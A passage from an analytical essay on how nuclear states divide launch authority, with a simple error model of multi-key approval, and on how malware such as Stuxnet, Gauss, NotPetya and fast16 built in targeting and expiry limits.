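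The Federation of American Scientists' undated page *Strategic Command and Control* reports that the briefcases were falling into disrepair and that the central system occasionally dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send commands. A few silos or regiments also reported that they were in "combat mode", although the main system could still prevent a launch. Russian officials repeatedly denied that control was weakening. If the reports are right, the faults in the central system made the weapons less usable, which undermines the "always" half of the always/never dilemma more than the "never" half.

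### Perimeter

Leaders who wait for nuclear explosions before ordering retaliation may be killed before they can give the order. The Soviet Union prepared for this with Perimeter, a backup system often called the "Dead Hand". The Moscow Times (2020) repeats the usual description, in which Perimeter would launch missiles automatically. Designers did originally propose this. A leader who feared an attack could have switched the system on, and it would have ordered retaliation unless someone stopped it within a set time.

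Soviet leaders rejected that version because the countdown might have proved impossible to stop. Podvig, citing Soviet documents, writes that the command system never operated in an automatic mode. As he and the 2001 chapter describe it, a reserve command post may order retaliation only if three conditions hold:

1. The supreme commander has given permission in advance, probably along with the preliminary command.
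2. The post has lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff's main command center.
3. Sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

The post would then launch rockets that fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the launch order and codes. A person still has to decide, though nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom that person has.

Perimeter is a form of pre-delegation with a safeguard that the American version apparently lacked. Its equipment checks for lost communications and nuclear explosions, so a general at the reserve post can't simply claim that Moscow has been destroyed. But silo missiles can respond to the rockets without any action by their crews, which removes the last officers who might notice that something was wrong.

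Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* carries an Interfax report that Russia has modernized Perimeter, which suggests the system is still in use.

### China's mountain depot

In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Cunningham (2019) writes that any alert or use of nuclear weapons must be authorized by both the military leaders on the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the political leaders on the Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee. The Soviet Union had the same requirement but gave it up. Since 1967 the Central Military Commission has commanded China's missile force directly, bypassing the regional commanders who control the other services.

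According to Cunningham, China stored the warheads for its land-based missiles in peacetime in a depot tunneled into a mountain in Shaanxi province. The warheads could leave only after the leaders raised the alert level. At the lowest of three levels, missiles and warheads stay apart. At the second, the units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the third they are ready to do so. The depot has the same military rank as a missile base, so presumably no base commander can order it to hand over a warhead.

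The weapons probably have coded locks as well. In the 1990s, Chinese weapon scientists asked the United States for help with locks but received none. Cunningham thinks China then developed its own, received help from Russia, or both. She notes that locks would have made separate storage redundant, yet China kept it even though it made the force easier to destroy. In her view, this shows that China's leaders put strict control ahead of the force's survival. She also found no evidence that they had ever delegated launch authority in advance.

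It is not publicly known who holds the unlock codes. Orders probably pass from the commission through the headquarters of the Rocket Force, as the missile service is now called. The headquarters can bypass the intermediate levels and send orders directly to a launch company. Distant commanders can watch the preparations on live video. If every communications link fails, an officer can carry the order to the unit by hand.

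An officer can't reach a submarine at sea. The submarine also can't get its warheads after an attack, so it must already carry complete weapons if it is to retaliate. In 2019 Cunningham could not establish whether Chinese submarines carried nuclear missiles in peacetime. She warned that the difficulty of reaching them might lead China's leaders to consider delegating launch authority in advance.

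### Loaded silos

The land-based force has come under similar pressure. The Pentagon's annual report on China, published in December 2025, estimates that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles (Breaking Defense, *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). The Pentagon believes they are meant for "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch before the first enemy warhead exploded. Summarizing the report, Erickson (2025) writes that China can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and issue an alert within three to four minutes, and that it carried out rapid launches in December 2024. In 2019, Cunningham expected China to need about another decade before it could adopt such a posture.

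A missile can't launch within minutes if its warhead is in a mountain hundreds of miles away. Either China has mounted warheads on some of these missiles in peacetime, or it plans to mount them in a crisis and could launch quickly only then. Loaded silos don't show which is true, because a silo can hold a missile without a nuclear warhead. Either way, once the warheads are mounted, China loses the time that separate storage provided. Some of the Chinese strategists Cunningham cites opposed launch on warning because it leaves so little margin for a false alarm.

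### An almost empty commission

The high command has also changed. The Central Military Commission is supposed to have seven members. In January 2026 the government announced investigations of its vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, who headed the military's joint staff. On August 28 it removed them from the state commission, leaving two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). They are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general in charge of fighting corruption. In September the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu from the party, and The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that key posts were still vacant.

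The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* argues that the commission has become an extension of Xi's will and that his isolation makes military miscalculation more likely. Ehret and Cantrill's *'Bombshell'* (January 2026) quotes Steve Tsang, a China scholar in London, who expected officers to be less likely to offer advice Xi might dislike. It also quotes James Char, a Singapore-based specialist on the Chinese military, who saw no significant loss of readiness.

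The commission may never have been a real second key. The army's newspaper accused the two generals of undermining a system that gives ultimate responsibility to the chairman, which implies that the other members could advise Xi but not overrule him. If Cunningham's account is right, a launch still requires the Standing Committee's consent, although Xi leads that body too. The purge therefore probably removed few vetoes, but it did remove senior officers who might have told Xi that a warning looked false, just as China was acquiring the means to launch on a warning.

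### The 2024 statement on human control

On November 16, 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not define human control or include any means of verification.

The American and Chinese governments could accept Biden and Xi's statement on human control without changing much. It would rule out an automatic Perimeter, but Russia was not a party and its own leaders had already rejected that design. China's automated command network is compatible with the statement because it transmits orders that people have given. Software that assesses a warning and recommends a response is also compatible, as long as a person makes the final choice. A leader who approved a computer's false report after two minutes would still formally have exercised human control. The statement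 also doesn't specify how many people should take part in the decision.

### Pakistan's army chief

On paper, Pakistan gives control of its nuclear weapons to a committee, the National Command Authority. The prime minister chairs it, and its members have included senior ministers and the heads of the armed services. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, manages an arsenal of about 170 warheads.

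Khalid Kidwai, a general who ran Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division for more than a decade, said that the country had the functional equivalent of the two-person rule and of permissive action links, the coded locks used on US nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials have also described a procedure in which two people, and in some cases three, must authenticate a code. "Functional equivalent" could mean a lock inside the warhead or something much simpler, and no independent expert has publicly confirmed which. Outside analysts have generally assumed that Pakistan stores warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. If they are right, this separation would be a more important safeguard than the locks until a crisis began.

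Pakistan's division of control changed in November 2025, when a constitutional amendment created the post of chief of defence forces, which the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also holds. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that he will have full command of the Strategic Plans Division. The Indian magazine The Week goes further in *There is now only one power czar in Pakistan* (2025), saying that the army chief alone would now have the powers that had belonged to the National Command Authority.

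The law that reorganized the command does not support such a broad claim. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* abolishes the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and creates a Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander for three years, but only from among army generals and on the army chief's recommendation. No court may question the appointment. The act does not mention the National Command Authority or say who may order the use of nuclear weapons.

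The prime minister may therefore still have a formal say in any nuclear order. But the new commander reports through the army's chain of command, according to *Pakistan Army*, a country report from the European Union's asylum agency. If the Strategic Plans Division holds the codes, as seems likely, the people who look after them now answer to the army chief. Locks and two-person rules would not restrain him if his subordinates accepted his order as valid.

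### India's scientists

India divides custody between civilians and soldiers. In its Nuclear Command Authority, a political council under the prime minister authorizes use. An executive council advises the political council and carries out its orders. The Nautilus Institute's *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* describes a long rivalry between civilian authorities and the military and warns that little about the system is public.

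The civilian scientists who developed India's nuclear weapons kept custody of some of the parts. According to the Indian Defence Review, the atomic energy establishment and the defense research organization each hold some of the weapon parts, and the armed services hold the delivery systems. A complete weapon therefore needs the cooperation of three institutions. A general who wanted to use one without permission would first have to persuade civilians to cooperate, as with the early American bombs, whose capsules were in civilian custody.

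Two newer kinds of weapon make it hard for India to keep warheads separate from missiles. India launches its long-range Agni-V missile from a sealed canister. Opening the canister to add a warhead would take time, so the missile is ready for quick use only if the warhead is already mounted. Submarines make separation even harder. When India announced in 2018 that the missile submarine Arihant had completed a deterrent patrol, it implied that complete weapons had been at sea, far from the scientists who were supposed to hold the parts. Some other control must replace the scientists' custody, presumably a lock or a code sent from ashore, but India has published no details.

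A code sent from shore also depends on communications, and contact with submarines during an attack is a main problem for India's command, according to the Indian Defence Review. India and Pakistan are neighbors, so a missile could arrive within minutes. Mian (2012) stresses how difficult it is in a crisis to ensure that weapons are used only when their owners intend. Separate custody is most likely to end in a crisis, when each government wants its weapons ready and fears that the other is assembling its own.

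### Britain's submarine crews

Britain does without most of these devices. Trident missiles on submarines have been its only nuclear weapons since 1998, when it retired its last air-dropped bomb, the WE177. Only the prime minister may order a strike. When Keir Starmer visited HMS Vanguard in March 2025, the captain showed him where the submarine's launch key was stored, as The Japan Times (2025) reported.

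According to the UK Defence Journal, British Trident has no PALs and needs no external code to launch. The order passes from the prime minister down the Royal Navy's chain of command. In 1995, Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether the missiles would have coded devices and who would control them (Hansard, *HL Deb 07 March 1995 vol 562 c18WA*). The minister declined to comment in detail and said only that the deterrent was fully independent.

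Britain has long preferred discipline to coded locks. According to papers that the BBC reported in 2007, the government's chief scientific adviser recommended the locks in the 1960s, but the Navy objected to any suggestion that its senior officers might disobey orders. The BBC also found that the Royal Air Force had armed the WE177 nuclear bomb with a key like the one for a bicycle lock.

Britain's reliance on its crews makes more sense given its plan for the death of the prime minister. New prime ministers write "letters of last resort", which tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. According to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, they write them on their first day in office, after a briefing on the damage a missile would cause. A coded lock would conflict with these letters, as it does with American pre-delegation. Britain could avoid the conflict by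 keeping the code in the safe with the letter, but the lock would then do little to restrain the crew.

The US Navy's old argument for leaving coded locks off its submarines also applies to Britain's, and it is just as weak against the threat from insiders. Britain's earlier submarines carried the Polaris A-3 missile, whose launch circuits had worried American safety reviewers.

The table compares the five states. "Apart" means that warheads are away from their missiles or aircraft in peacetime.

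| State | Who decides | Who holds the codes | Warheads apart? | Coded locks? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President; the defense minister and chief of the General Staff probably take part | General Staff | No for silo and submarine missiles; yes for bombers | Yes, added late; the launch network also stays disconnected | Fair for the late Soviet system, from memoirs and interviews; poor for today |
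| China | Central Military Commission and Politburo Standing Committee; Xi leads both | Not public | Yes for land-based missiles as of 2019; now doubtful for silos and unclear for submarines | Probably | Fair on organization, from Chinese military texts; poor on locks and recent changes |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority on paper; the army chief's influence has grown since 2025 | Probably the Strategic Plans Division | Generally assumed | Officials claim an equivalent | Good on the 2025 law; official claims only on locks |
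| India | Political council under the prime minister | Not public | Traditionally yes; unlikely on submarine patrols and doubtful for sealed missiles | No details published | Poor |
| Britain | Prime minister | No outside code reported | No | Reportedly none | Good on who decides; fair on locks, because the government will not discuss details |

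## When does a second key prevent a mistake?

Governments that divide control over nuclear weapons assume that two people will make mistakes less often than one. That is usually true, but a second key also blocks some proper actions, and it prevents far fewer mistakes when both holders believe the same false report.

### Two kinds of error

A key-holder is a person or office whose consent an action requires. Suppose each holder approves a mistaken action with probability p and refuses a sound one with probability q. If two holders must both consent and they err independently, a mistaken action goes ahead only when both approve it, which has probability p². A sound action is blocked when at least one holder refuses it, which has probability 1−(1−q)².

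If p and q are both 0.1, a single holder would let through 10 percent of mistaken actions and block 10 percent of sound ones. Requiring two keys would let through 1 percent of mistaken actions and block 19 percent of sound ones, which helps meet the "never" goal but makes the "always" goal harder to meet. All the figures in the model are illustrative, because the real error rates are unknown.

Under k-of-n authorization, any k of n holders can approve an action. With two of three, a mistaken action goes ahead if two or all three holders wrongly approve it. The probability of this is 3p²(1−p)+p³, or 2.8 percent. The chance of wrongly blocking an action is also 2.8 percent, because blocking takes two refusals. Both error rates are lower than a single holder's, and the rule can still work when one holder is dead or out of reach.

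Economists have studied companies in the same way. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) treat an organization as an arrangement of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), they had claimed that enough fallible decision makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if each did better than chance, and that only the cost prevents it. In the model, similarly, requiring three of five holders to agree would bring both error rates below 1 percent.

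The best rule also depends on how often mistaken actions are proposed. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions are mistaken. Requiring two keys instead of one then stops, on average, 0.9 more of the mistaken actions and blocks 89 more of the sound ones. The second key is worth having only if a mistake does more than about 100 times as much harm as blocking a sound action. A nuclear first strike could easily meet that test, especially if the key holders can reconsider a refusal the next day. Retaliation within minutes is a harder case, because a refusal may be final.

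The value of p depends on what the holder has to judge. A missile officer checks only whether an order is genuine, so p and p² are both close to 1 when a genuine order is based on a false warning. Adding more officers with the same job would change almost nothing.

### Common-cause error

Key-holders make a common-cause error when they all rely on the same faulty source or assumption. To add this to the model, suppose the holders in effect share one judgment with probability c and otherwise judge independently. If two keys are required, both holders wrongly approve with probability cp+(1−c)p².

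With c at 0.3, that comes to 3.7 percent, nearly four times the figure for independent holders. A third required key lowers it only to 3.1 percent. Adding more keys can't bring it below cp, which is 3 percent, because extra holders don't prevent a mistake when they all share one judgment.

| Rule (p = q = 0.1, illustrative) | Wrongful approvals, independent | Wrongful refusals, independent | Wrongful approvals, c = 0.3 | Wrongful refusals, c = 0.3 |
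|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of two | 1% | 19% | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 3.1% | 22.0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

When everyone must consent, people who think alike seldom block one another, so there are also fewer wrongful refusals. A military that cares most about "always" therefore has some reason to train its officers to think alike, even though they will then miss the same mistakes.

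If a president and a defense secretary rely on the same warning, c may be close to 1, and requiring two keys would protect against a false alarm little better than requiring one. The same would be true if everyone who had to approve a strike on an AI data center had read the same intelligence report.

### Can extra checks do harm?

In the model, requiring another key never increases wrongful approvals. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks it can in real organizations. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He warned that extra guards might make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

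Adding a backup can backfire when one part's failure can destroy the others. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for example by starting a fire. If any one engine can keep the plane flying and failures are rare, a second engine cuts the risk of losing all power by about a fifth. A third makes the risk higher than with one engine, because it adds another engine that could destroy the rest. Boeing made a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. Similarly, an extra guard could be working for the attackers. The danger from extra key-holders depends on the approval rule. If any two holders can approve, there are three possible pairs of conspirators among three holders and ten among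 five.

Sagan's second reason is shirking. People, unlike engines, know about each other and may take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who were supposed to identify some helicopters independently. The second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

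The third reason is that people take greater risks when they feel protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after two rubber seals in a rocket joint failed in the cold. The night before, four senior managers at the company that made the rocket had supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the second seal would hold if the first did not. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the decision instead to rules and habits that had gradually made abnormal risks seem acceptable. On either account, the managers had treated the second seal as a backup even though the same cold could disable both.

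Critics accept that these things happen but doubt that they usually outweigh the benefit. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the result depends on Sagan's assumptions. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The best force then has two guards, and a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumes that each added guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. The force then improves up to five guards and declines only slowly after that. He notes that there is no public data on which curve is right, and that Sagan himself does not recommend against adding guards. A larger force can also keep two people present wherever a single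 traitor could cause a catastrophe.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a guard force using Sagan's three hypotheses. Shared failure made the system backfire, while shirking made it less efficient and worsened the shared failures. Greater risk-taking alone did not make it backfire. The simulation clarifies the argument but isn't independent evidence, because its rules come from the hypotheses it tests. Sagan later said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017) that his exchange with Bunn made them both realize how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

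The model suggests that when two keys are required and the holders err independently, they do worse than one careful holder only if shirking raises p for each of them from 0.1 to more than 0.32. A second key can therefore help prevent mistakes even when the holders are quite lazy, but a shared false belief undermines it much more.

### The flight from Minot

In August 2007, crews at Minot mistakenly loaded six nuclear warheads onto a bomber. They meant to send 12 cruise missiles without warheads to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, six on each of two racks called pylons. According to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, staff at Minot had decided to replace one of the pylons with another. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for daily work, so the crews' list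 still included a pylon whose warheads nobody had removed.

Four groups were supposed to check what the missiles carried before takeoff:

1. The crew that opened the storage building had to verify every weapon inside, which should have taken about 45 minutes. They did not do it properly.
2. The convoy crew had to check the missiles again before towing them. To save time, they were already hitching up the trailer while the first crew was at work.
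3. The crew chief at the aircraft accepted the missiles without checking them.
4. A navigator looked at only one missile, and it was on the pylon without warheads.

Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012) write in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile* that the crew chief had no training for work with nuclear weapons. They also conclude that no technical order required him to check a load that everyone expected to be non-nuclear. The Defense Science Board disagrees, saying the same checklist applied whatever the missiles carried. Some crew members did not think the instruction to "verify" the payload meant a physical check.

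The four groups were not independent. They all believed the missiles were harmless, and armed and inert missiles looked the same unless someone peered through a small window in each one. If the groups had been independent and each had missed the warheads one time in ten, all four would have missed them only once in 10,000 such errors. Minot had once marked inert missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to check serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons as they changed hands, although it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles.

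The bomber stood at Barksdale for nine hours with no special guard. The convoy crew there presumably expected harmless missiles too, but they followed the checklist, looked through the windows and found the warheads. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) hearing, the chairman, Carl Levin, said that for more than 36 hours nobody had noticed that the warheads were missing.

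Sagan's worry about shirking fits some of this, since a crew that expects three more checks has less reason to do the first one well. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay by the design researcher Don Norman, adds to Sagan's list the problem that conscientious workers defeat checks that get in the way of the job. Minot is an example of this too, because the crews who overlapped their tasks were trying to finish on time. The Air Force told the senators that the cause was a breakdown of leadership and discipline in a small group at the two bases, while the Defense Science Board blamed more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work. The board's explanation is more persuasive, because inspectors had also failed to notice how far the procedures had slipped.

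### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of an officer preventing a nuclear attack comes from the Soviet submarine B-59, and the evidence for it is weaker. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped signaling charges to force B-59 to surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire it, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) credits him with the existence of most people alive today.

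Soviet submariners remember what happened differently. The account of Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board, appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordering the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouting that they would sink the Americans even if they died. According to Orlov, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

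Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, gave a different account in 2012, in which B-59 had already surfaced. American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon, and Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

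Ketov was not there, and the National Security Archive notes that Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, a talk in Moscow in 1997, he did not claim to have stopped anything. He described the blinding lights and said a commander could have dived by instinct and then taken the gunfire for an attack. He also attacked the press reports about the torpedo as part of a campaign to defame Soviet commanders, so he had a motive to play down the incident. A report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention it.

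Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes Arkhipov casting a formal veto. Orlov says the captain consulted two officers and then decided. According to the National Security Archive's commentary, a commander was certainly authorized to use his weapons in war. The rule requiring three officers to agree may therefore be a later embellishment, or it may have existed but played no part that day. Russian records of the submarines' mission might settle this, but they were still classified in 2022.

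If Ketov is right, Arkhipov helped because he could see something that the captain, Savitsky, had missed. He was also chief of staff of the whole brigade, so he presumably did not depend on Savitsky for his career. By luck, the blocked stairway gave him time to speak. In Orlov's version, the officers had much the same information, and the conversation may have helped mainly by giving the angry captain time to cool down. A second key is useful for creating that delay, but the delay would not have prevented a mistake if everyone aboard had calmly believed that war had started.

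### What makes keys independent

Separate information matters most. If the holders of two required keys get better at checking facts for themselves, so that c falls from 0.3 to 0.1, wrongful approvals drop from 3.7 to 1.9 percent. Adding a third key while c stays at 0.3 lowers them only to 3.1 percent and blocks more sound actions. The second holder should therefore use a different source, such as another sensor or another team of analysts, and form a view before hearing the first holder's. At Minot, this would have meant looking through the window before reading the work list.

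The holders also need separate superiors. Suppose a commander and his deputy are both well informed, but the commander writes the deputy's performance reports and has already approved the action. If that pressure raises the deputy's p from 0.1 to 0.5, two keys let through 5 percent of mistaken actions. A cabinet officer whom the president can dismiss faces the same pressure. Close colleagues of equal rank can put similar pressure on each other, as the missile officers who kept quiet about cheating did.

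Finally, a holder must be able to refuse without being punished. An organization that penalizes every delay but seldom traces a bad approval to the person who gave it will teach people to approve. The Defense Science Board wanted the Air Force to bring back signed transfers with serial numbers, which would at least show who had accepted a weapon without checking it.

Key holders who are free to refuse will refuse more sound actions as well as more mistaken ones. Suppose this freedom halves p, the chance that a holder approves a mistaken action, to 0.05 but doubles q, the chance that he refuses a sound one, to 0.2. Requiring both of two keys then blocks 36 percent of sound actions. Requiring two of three blocks about 10 percent and still lets through fewer than 1 percent of mistaken ones. Even 10 percent may be too many for a retaliatory launch, but if an attack can wait a day, there is time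 to ask a holder why he refused.

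## Can a cyber weapon carry its own limits?

Key-holders can reconsider an attack only while somebody can still stop it. The makers of a program that spreads by itself may soon lose control of it, so they have to build in any restraint before they release it. They can add a targeting constraint, which lets the program do damage only on machines that match its intended target. They can also set an expiry date, after which it stops spreading or acting.

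Stuxnet, a sabotage program that security researchers discovered in 2010 and generally attribute to the United States and Israel, had built-in limits. It infected about 100,000 computers, but the only physical damage publicly linked to it was at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

### A weapon that nobody could call back

Stuxnet attacked programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. Engineers often program these from Windows computers that have no internet connection. The security company Symantec concluded in a February 2011 analysis that the attackers could not count on sending instructions to the target computers. The attackers therefore put everything the sabotage required into the program itself.

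Stuxnet's makers kept some control at first. Infected computers with an internet connection contacted two servers, which could send them new code, and infected computers on the same local network passed newer versions to one another. After Stuxnet was discovered, defenders redirected the servers' addresses, and the makers lost that channel. From then on, only the limits already in the code could restrain the copies in circulation, whereas a submarine crew that loses contact with headquarters can still use its judgment.

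### Limits on spreading

Stuxnet copied itself onto USB sticks because people use them to carry data to isolated computers. Once a stick had infected three computers, the program deleted itself from the stick. An infected computer also stopped infecting new sticks after 21 days.

The cap slowed the spread but did not limit the total number of infected computers. If every stick infects three computers and each of those infects one new stick, the tenth round alone adds 59,049 computers. The cap also did not apply to local networks, where Stuxnet could copy itself between computers without a stick.

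Stuxnet's makers were once more cautious. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyzes an older version that was in circulation by November 2007. That version spread only through the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, so it reached mainly people who worked with that equipment. The table compares it with the version that caused most of the infections Symantec traced.

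| | Version 0.5 | Version of March 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of spreading | Siemens project files, on USB sticks or shared by people | Project files, USB sticks directly, and several routes across local networks |
| Cap for one USB stick | None reported | Three computers |
| Check before damage | Siemens S7-417 controller; equipment labels and layout like those at Natanz | Siemens S7-315 controller; at least 33 motor drives from two manufacturers |
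| Sabotage | Closing valves to raise the gas pressure | Changing the speed of the centrifuges |
| Stop date for new infections | July 4, 2009 | June 24, 2012 |

McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether version 0.5 had worked. Its makers later switched to a more aggressive program, which suggests that version 0.5 had not fully met their goals. The makers faced a form of the always/never dilemma, because a program that hardly spreads may never reach an isolated plant. Symantec thought they might have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target.

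### The check before any damage

The check on damage was much stricter than the limits on spreading. Stuxnet's later versions looked for one type of controller, then counted the connected frequency converter drives, which set motor speeds, from two manufacturers, one in Iran and one in Finland. Such drives also run water systems and gas pipelines, so finding them was not enough to identify the target. Stuxnet recorded the drives' frequencies for about 13 days and began the sabotage only after enough readings fell between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz. About 27 days later, it cut the frequency to 2 hertz before bringing it back to 1,064. During the sabotage, it showed the operators normal readings from earlier.

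Stuxnet 0.5 checked the plant's layout. It read the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors, which had to include a module number from A21 to A28. Public descriptions of Natanz mention modules in that range. The centrifuges also had to be in groups of 164, arranged in 15 stages with the right number in each. The program then waited about a month until the plant was running steadily. McDonald and colleagues explain that it repeated the identification whenever engineers loaded new code onto the controller, in case the plant had changed.

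Even this careful design put unrelated plants at some risk. The 2010 versions of Stuxnet contained an unfinished copy of the valve attack that could not run. But if an unrelated plant's controller had a data block with the same number as one of Stuxnet's, the program could overwrite three bytes of it. Symantec warned that this might disrupt the controller, but reported no case where it did. Luck may therefore be part of the reason the recorded damage was selective.

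### What the stop dates did

Version 0.5 stopped infecting computers on July 4, 2009. Its makers compiled a replacement on June 22, and it infected its first computer about 12 hours later. They evidently treated the July date as a deadline for the next version. In April 2010 they released another version, which set a later date for USB spreading to stop.

The June 24, 2012, cutoff came about three years after the first of the new versions appeared. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, from the security company Kaspersky, notes that each of the program's routes for spreading had its own end date. The program stopped using a flaw in Windows printing on June 1, 2011, and was set to stop using another network flaw in January 2030. The 2030 date probably mattered little, because the installer refused to run after June 2012. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers meant to update the program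 by June 2011 and retire or replace it by June 2012.

The final date came two years after the discovery, too late to contain the spread. It did keep forgotten copies from infecting computers indefinitely, at least where the computer's clock was right. Neither company says it undid changes that Stuxnet had already made to a controller.

### Wide spread, narrow damage

By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, which had connected from more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 percent were in Iran, which leaves around 40,000 elsewhere. The count excludes isolated computers because they could not reach the control servers. It also leaves out new infections in Iran after August 22, probably because the country had blocked the connections.

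Each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through. By February 2011, Symantec had used these lists to trace 12,000 infections, across 1,800 network domains, back to ten initial infections at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Symantec thought the program had spread beyond them through their work with partners.

The program apparently broke no machinery outside Natanz, but it still took up the time of people whose computers it infected. A careful administrator who finds an intruder's code usually wipes the computer and reinstalls everything, whether or not the code did any damage. If that took two hours per machine, cleaning 100,000 computers would take about 100 working years.

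### Gauss and NotPetya

Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky announced in 2012, had a stronger targeting constraint. Its makers encrypted the payload so that only a computer with a particular configuration would supply the key. On any other machine, neither the program nor anyone studying it could decrypt the payload. Researchers were still trying in 2013. By contrast, analysts could read Stuxnet's checks and work out its target.

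The encryption in Gauss resembles the coded lock on a nuclear weapon in that the information needed to unlock it is kept elsewhere. A headquarters holds the code for a nuclear weapon, but the missing information for Gauss was on the victim's own computer. Encryption of this kind prevents the payload from running on the wrong machine, but an unauthorized person could still release the program.

NotPetya shows what can happen without effective limits. In June 2017 attackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. That choice of software aimed the first infections at Ukraine, but nothing in the program confined it to that country. It spread automatically through every network it entered, including those of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, and made computers unusable without checking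 whose they were. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of its network. In 2018 Tom Bossert, the president's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired that a White House assessment had estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program that dates back to 2005. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) says that it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. The program altered the results of software for high-precision calculations and physical simulations. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was designed to spread so that a whole facility would get the same wrong answers. Because of this common-cause error, an engineer who repeated a doubtful calculation on a colleague's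 computer would have found the wrong result confirmed.

It altered a program only when the code matched one of about a hundred patterns. SecurityWeek lists three engineering packages as possible targets, one of which Iran reportedly used in nuclear weapons work, but the researchers had not identified the exact programs. This kind of check can't tell who owns the software, so unless the patterns were narrower than they appear, a civilian engineer using the same package on an infected network would also have got false results.

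Fast16 also had an accidental expiry date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that the malware's central component does not run on Windows 7 or later. This limit is unreliable because industrial sites often keep old computers for many years.

The malware ZionSiphon, which the security company Darktrace described in 2026, shows how a check can fail. It appears to target Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* reports that text in the code points to anti-Israel hackers, so it may not be a state weapon. The program was supposed to run only on Israeli networks and delete itself anywhere else. According to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report*, a coding error makes this check always fail, so the program often deletes itself even on machines it was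 meant to attack. Jimmy Wylie of the security company Dragos told The Hacker News (2026) that the code was "broken" and could not have set unsafe chlorine levels.

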